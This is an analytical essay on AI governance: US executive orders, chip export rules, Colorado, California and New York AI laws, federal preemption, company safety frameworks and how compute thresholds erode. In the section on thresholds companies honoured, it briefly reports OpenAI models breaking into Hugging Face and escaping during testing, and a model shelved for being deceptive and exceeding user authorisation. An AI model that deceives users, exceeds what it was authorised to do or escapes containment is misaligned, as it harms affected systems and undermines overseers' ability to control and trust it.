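President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, very capable models. According to the Federal Register (2023), the companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of testing it for dangerous abilities.

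The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations until the department chose its own technical conditions, which it had to update regularly. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take just under 12 days.

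The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. The administration could therefore impose the duty, and its successor could end it, without a new vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when the administration left office.

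The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, a clear political reversal. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions on subjects ranging from climate change to the border. It calls the previous administration's practices unpopular, inflationary and radical, but gives no reason specific to AI.

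The threshold had lasted less than 15 months when it was revoked, just as released models were beginning to reach it. Grok-3, one of the first publicly available models above 10^26, came out the following month.

### Chip quotas that nobody enforced

The Biden administration issued its other large compute rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies could buy unlimited chips, unless their parent company was based in one of the other two groups. Exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes would usually be refused, and every other country had a quota.

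The standard quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 doing 16-bit operations scores 4,992, so the quota was equivalent to about 158,000 A100s. That many chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year at their rated speed. A country could get up to twice the quota by giving the United States satisfactory security commitments.

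The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers that had already published their weights were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explained that a "three-year roadmap" would give industry predictability. It left allocations for future years unspecified because security needs and the industry were changing.

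Some experienced lawyers expected much of the rule to survive. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), written ten days after the change of president, advised companies to start planning. The firm pointed out that many agencies had worked on the rule and that the threats it addressed had not changed with the election.

On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Anyone could have made both objections on the day the rule came out, so new information explains little of the reversal.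 Chip companies and some allied governments had protested, but the change of president probably mattered most.

A year after the rescission was announced, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not begun the formal steps to remove it. Exporters therefore still had legal duties under the rule, although the government had publicly promised not to enforce them. GAO also decided that this promise was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

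In February 2026 the department sent other agencies a draft replacement that considered making foreign countries invest in American data centres, or give security guarantees, before they could buy 200,000 chips or more. It withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration.

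Most of the diffusion rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new regulation removed these provisions, including the control on model weights, and added new controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units, or about 2,400 A100s. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

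The diffusion rule had tried to close the same loophole, which let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Gibson Dunn was therefore wrong about the quotas but partly right that the concerns behind them would outlast the election. Politics may also have affected the timing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes growing criticism from both parties that month over how the administration had policed chip sales to China.

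### A voluntary review of new models

The Trump administration also moved back towards checking new models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the change in the administration's approach to Mythos and a similar OpenAI system.

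President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. Nearly two weeks before, the president had postponed signing a version because he thought it could hinder America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The final text states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

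The order replaces a compute threshold with a capability threshold. A model is a "covered frontier model" if agencies decide, through a classified testing process, that it is good enough at cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself doesn't define the term, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

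Secrecy may be sensible for tests of hacking ability, but it makes it harder to tell whether the promise is being kept. If officials quietly raised the level at which a model is covered, hardly anyone outside government and the companies would know, so the government's reputation would not suffer.

A voluntary scheme can still have some force. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so developers have reason to think that refusing to cooperate could lead to harsher action. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", along with an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of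 regulating them.

A later president could cancel Executive Order 14409 as easily as President Trump cancelled 14110. But voluntary rules sometimes become mandatory. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, gives the example of a cybersecurity framework that a federal standards agency published in 2014, following an order by President Obama. Auditors began to organise their reviews of federal agencies around it, and in 2017, after the presidency had changed parties, an order by President Trump required agencies to use it.

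President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, by contrast, never became binding. It began in 2012 as a voluntary code, and the administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make it enforceable, but no member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's ability to put pressure on its own agencies through their budgets and on contractors through purchasing rules. It had no such hold over companies like Facebook. Since the government is a large buyer of AI, Liu thinks it could use this kind of pressure for model reviews. The explanation is plausible but largely untested, since it rests on one example of each outcome.

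### Colorado's law, delayed and then replaced

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. Its deployment threshold was much like the one in the EU's high-risk rules. From February 2026, companies that built or used AI to help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, would have to take reasonable care to prevent it from discriminating.

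Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with stated reservations and asked legislators to revise it in 2025, before it applied. His request gave companies a reason to wait from the day he signed.

Legislators failed to agree on changes to the law in their regular 2025 session. The governor called a special session that August, partly to deal with the law, but they agreed only to move its start date to 30 June 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, a working group that included legislators, the governor's office and the attorney general's office met in the autumn and published a proposal on 17 March 2026 that its own members thought needed more work.

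Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the original law. The company argued that parts of the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed weakening the law. The US Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 9 May. The governor signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the original law would have applied. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

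| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence an important decision about a person |
| Discrimination | New duty to take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required in some cases | Dropped |
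| Rights of the person affected | Notice, correction of data, appeal | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review |
| Detailed state rules | Optional | Required by 1 January 2027 |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement is still broader than California's comparable regulations, because it covers any tool that materially influences a human decision, not only tools that substantially replace one. It also requires developers to give their customers documentation on a tool's training data, its limits and how to monitor it.

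Sources disagree about whom the new law exempts. EPIC objects that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt from its requirements. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the new law removed conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, so it covers more businesses. Both could be right, since the new law also excludes uses such as fraud prevention and cybersecurity.

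The change is defensible, because someone refused a loan may get more help from an explanation and a human review than from an assessment in the lender's files. But individual rights are a poor way to find patterns across applicants. If a hiring tool rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men, the employer can give each rejected woman a plausible reason, and none of them will see the difference in rejection rates. The impact assessments that Colorado dropped were meant to catch this sort of problem.

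Democrats controlled Colorado's governorship and both legislative chambers from the law's passage to its replacement, so a change of party cannot explain what happened. Time inconsistency fits better, although Governor Polis had doubts from the start and later backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but the working group had published its proposal before xAI sued. No new evidence seems to have shown that discrimination by AI was rarer than legislators had thought in 2024.

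The long delay made the law easy to renegotiate. Legislators had 20 months between the governor's signature and the date the law was first due to apply, and they later added five more. Opponents could try again in each session, and the approaching date made supporters more willing to accept a weaker law. Companies that had prepared impact assessments for June 2026 had spent money on work the state no longer requires.

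Another delay to the January date looks fairly unlikely, because Colorado's legislature does not return until later that month and could act sooner only in a special session. How strictly the state will enforce the law is less certain. Only the attorney general can bring cases, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation first. The current attorney general, Phil Weiser, leaves office in January, so his successor will make the early enforcement decisions.

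### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

State laws aimed at the developers of the largest models have done better so far. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to apply on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. Illinois has also adopted a frontier law, SB 315. These laws define frontier developers by the same threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden's order used, although that order is no longer in force.

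California's legislature made large concessions to get SB 53. In 2024 it had passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, hire outside auditors every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Many AI companies and investors fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then requested the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which emphasised transparency.

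SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, contains none of those three requirements. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and, before releasing a new model, explain how they assessed it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The AI Act would allow a fine of up to €15 million for a company of that size.

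New York followed a similar path, but did much of its bargaining after the legislature had voted. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and would have applied 90 days after becoming law. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a text closer to California's. She signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in March 2026.

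The amended act drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also moves the start to January 2027, so a frontier law has been postponed too. New York kept some provisions that California lacks, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a dedicated office to oversee developers.

Colorado therefore differs less from these states than it first appears to, because the most burdensome duties never took effect in any of them. Colorado enacted a demanding law and weakened it before it applied. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill and signed a weaker one the next year, while New York's governor got the demanding parts removed as a condition of signing. But California and New York had mostly settled the argument by the time their governors signed, so opponents had less to gain by reopening it. Scheffler's study of the Affordable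 Care Act found a similar trade-off between getting a provision enacted and making it last.

SB 53 also gave its opponents little time. It began to apply 94 days after the governor signed it, and the legislature was not in session during that period. Such short notice was possible because the duties were light and the main developers already published safety plans of some kind. The same notice would have been much harder on the many employers, lenders and hospitals that Colorado's law covered, most of which had never assessed an AI system.

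SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. It is too early to treat either as strong evidence that light rules for a few companies will last, though they have had a better start than Colorado's law.

### Federal preemption

Even if states keep the dates they set, Congress can preempt their laws by forbidding states to regulate a subject, and it can do so while setting few rules of its own. A preempted state law stays on the books but no longer binds anyone.

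In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked Colorado's law before it took effect, and probably SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well. According to EPIC, its opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of legislators. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

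The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Supporters had tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and adding exceptions, but that compromise collapsed shortly before the vote. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the effort, then joined almost every other senator in voting to remove the ban. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill.

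In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal that Congress could pass. States with laws the administration considers burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one's main effect is to make such laws harder for states to keep.

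Colorado's case suggests how this pressure works. The order criticised the state's discrimination rules by name, and the law firm Pillsbury connects the order to the Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case a few months later. The state then repealed many of the disputed provisions, and EPIC expects that some or all of the claims may have become moot. No court had to decide whether the law was constitutional. But Colorado was already rewriting the law, so it is hard to say how much effect the order had.

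Members of Congress have looked for a bargain in which developers accept some federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and block state rules on frontier AI for three years. If the block began in mid-2027, states would in theory regain the power to make such rules in mid-2030.

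But temporary preemption can become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. By the time a ban is due to expire, companies have got used to it and will lobby to keep it.

Representative Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the November 2026 version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Representative Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

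The redraft would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. If the federal rules gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, the original approach would suspend New York's 72-hour deadline for three years, whereas the redraft would leave it in force. Developers would then have much less reason to support a federal law, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

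### The new Congress

Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, so another attempt to block state laws without strong federal rules in return is unlikely to advance. The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the old Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

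The Democrats cannot pass a strict federal law alone. They need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. They also need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which takes 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so he may not want to sign a bill that protects the strictest of them.

Deadlock is probably the most likely result for 2027, and it favours the states because their laws take effect on fixed dates. The RAISE Act and Colorado's new law both start two days before the new Congress meets, so only the outgoing Congress could preempt them before they take effect, and it has less than four weeks left. Any later preemption would remove duties that developers had already started to meet.

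A scandal or a serious accident could break the deadlock in either direction. If voters demanded action, both parties might quickly accept a federal law, and preemption would be the obvious concession to offer reluctant Republicans. State legislatures may also tighten their own rules. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. The more the states' rules differ, the harder AI companies will push for a single federal law to replace them.

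## Capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks

Some AI developers began writing safety plans in 2023, well before California and New York required them. A company can revise its own plan whenever its leadership agrees, so fewer parties can block a change to its capability thresholds than to almost any government rule.

In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the company's "Critical" level for hacking. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them with no human help.

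The promise has no set date, but companies do much of the decisive testing when a model is nearly finished, after they have paid to train it and shortly before they can sell it. Keeping the promise is most expensive then, because customers may go to a rival during a delay.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed a model called Astra. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to try the model on a hardened browser and operating system. It concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level only after this additional testing.

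### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The deadline for publishing was the next major AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. These twelve make up 60% of the 20 signatories, but METR compiled this version of the list months after the deadline. About ten appear to have published a finished document before the Paris summit opened, and xAI had posted a draft. The list does not include Mistral, IBM or the Chinese developer Zhipu.

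Some signatories had little to do. When OpenAI (2025) reported its progress to the Paris summit, it pointed to the Preparedness Framework it had published five months before the Seoul meeting. It rewrote that framework two months after the summit.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last, and committed the company to pausing training if its models' capabilities outpaced those safeguards. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

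The early revisions were small, and some loosened the rules while others tightened them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its revisions and lapses. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

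In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is mostly in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Roughly, Anthropic would delay such a model if it believed it had a significant lead, and would match strong safeguards that its rivals had adopted.

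In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This adds nothing to the promise, since a company can always choose to pause.

Anthropic did take on new disclosure duties, and now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps this structure and the appendix on competitors.

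### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its original framework, OpenAI (2023) rated the risk of its models from low to critical. It would release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model whose risk remained critical.

The April 2025 revision replaced those ratings with two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The old rating already took safeguards into account, so a very capable model with good protection could have passed under either version. The change was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound when it contrasted the old limit of "medium risk" with the company's new willingness to release "high risk" models that had suitable protection.

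A new clause on competitors loosened the promise more clearly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

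OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found its reasons unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical review, considered the new structure more sensible but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident the company had to be in its safeguards.

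### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind (2024) set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model approached a level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" the model's deployment or development, or take extra steps to keep it below that level.

In the next version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its response "may involve" a halt, and warned that its use of the framework "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. It also added measures against models that deliberately deceive their developers.

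Most later changes made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated post). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed these levels and a higher security standard, but noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

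| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests at a "3-month interval" | "6 months" | Loosened |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No threshold for helping states | Help to "moderately resourced state programs" | Tightened |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Also excludes "sophisticated insiders" | Loosened |
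| Anthropic, February 2026 | "not to train or deploy" | "Commitments Related to Competitors" | Conditional on rivals, with more disclosure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only at "medium" or below | "we may adjust our requirements" | Conditional on rivals |
| Google, February 2025 | "would put on hold" | "may involve", "may depend on" | Loosened and conditional on rivals |
| Google, September 2025 | No manipulation threshold | "harmful manipulation" | Tightened |
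| Google, April 2026 | Critical levels only | "tracked capability levels" | Tightened |

All three companies have tied at least some of their promises to what their competitors do. The Seoul text contains no such exception.

### Thresholds that companies honoured

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that it could. It added filters that block dangerous requests and tightened the security around the model's weights. Google took similar precautions that August for a version of Gemini 2.5 that had reached an early-warning level for such weapons.

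*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI estimated that monitoring models during this work would increase their computing use by roughly 20%.

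OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, while an earlier model refused 59%. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining one in twelve. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

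This is probably the best evidence that a framework can slow a company down. But OpenAI's models had also just broken into Hugging Face, and the company cited both that incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the threshold alone would have made it pause.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

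No law required OpenAI to cancel the launch. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour, not because it had reached a new capability level, so the case is better evidence about OpenAI's release standards than about its capability thresholds. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier Astra, so cancelling cost it less than it would have cost a developer with nothing else to sell.

### Thresholds that companies rewrote first

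Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to trigger. The standard had required protection against theft by most company insiders, but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders, which could mean employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been reasonable, since such people are very hard to stop, but the timing suggests that the company would have struggled to meet the old standard.

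The 2026 rewrite followed a similar warning. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published the new policy two weeks later. A revision of that size must have taken much longer to write, so the warning cannot have prompted it. But Anthropic did give up its general promise to halt when its models were getting close to one of the thresholds tied to that promise.

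OpenAI combined the two approaches by applying the Critical threshold to Astra while it was already rewriting the framework that contained it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could make the rules stricter. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safeguards before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

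### The case for revising, and the reply

Companies wrote the early thresholds before they knew how to measure them. Even Anthropic's 2026 definition of rapid AI progress confused readers, who could not tell whether AI had to double researchers' productivity or the overall pace of progress. If half of progress comes from researchers and half from extra computing power, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 50%, so a model could cross the threshold on one reading and fall well short on the other. Anthropic settled on overall progress. Clarifications like this would pass the test of whether the people who wrote the original rule would have made the same change.

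The argument about competitors is harder to judge. In a public post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped its example would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but government action had been slow. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve without government help, and that less careful developers would set the pace if Anthropic stopped alone.

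Whether one developer would reduce the risk by stopping alone depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year through an accident in their own research. The combined risk is about 3.9%, and it falls to about 3.0% if one of them halts. But if the danger is a terrorist who needs only one poorly protected model, and the developer's three rivals already sell such models, its halt barely reduces the risk. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for misuse by customers than for models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

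Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of Anthropic's new policy, told *TIME* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm because there are no fixed thresholds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about the company's constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

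That fear is reasonable, because the companies' conditions depend on one another. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak protection, OpenAI may lower its requirements, and Google and Anthropic then have less reason to hold back. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this somewhat, but it measures OpenAI against the least careful developer, which could be a very low standard.

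A company that drops a promise to halt may still halt. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of its new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incidents. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and would have had no grounds under it to complain if Anthropic had not delayed.

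### What outside enforcement has added

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can now face a fine. But it may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier to ignore a threshold than to rewrite it.

Companies have also separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025. The most important promises, such as pledges to halt development, may therefore be in the document that is harder to enforce.

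California tried another route on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a judge to order changes, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

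If Bonta wins, even a voluntary promise could become expensive to break. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, or their lawyers might have them promise less in the next framework.

Enforcement also depends on whether outsiders can see what a company is doing. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord the White House had announced with the industry in September.

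Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI expects to deepen the access over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, has secured at least some independence. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

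OpenAI now wants shared capability limits, so that careful companies do not fall behind. InfoCom reports that the company would base them partly on a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

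## How technical change wears out a fixed compute number

When a company weakens a capability threshold in its own framework, outsiders can compare the old text with the new, but a compute threshold can lose its purpose without any change to its text. Developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so models like those the threshold once covered begin to fall below it. They also spend more on each new generation of models, so the threshold covers more models and companies every year.

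Because of these trends, lawmakers would have to lower the number over time to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models.

### How fast the number loses its meaning

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t after t years. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

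| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |

Recent estimates mostly fall in this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

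capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b rises as algorithms improve. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Looking at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gave a factor of 9.

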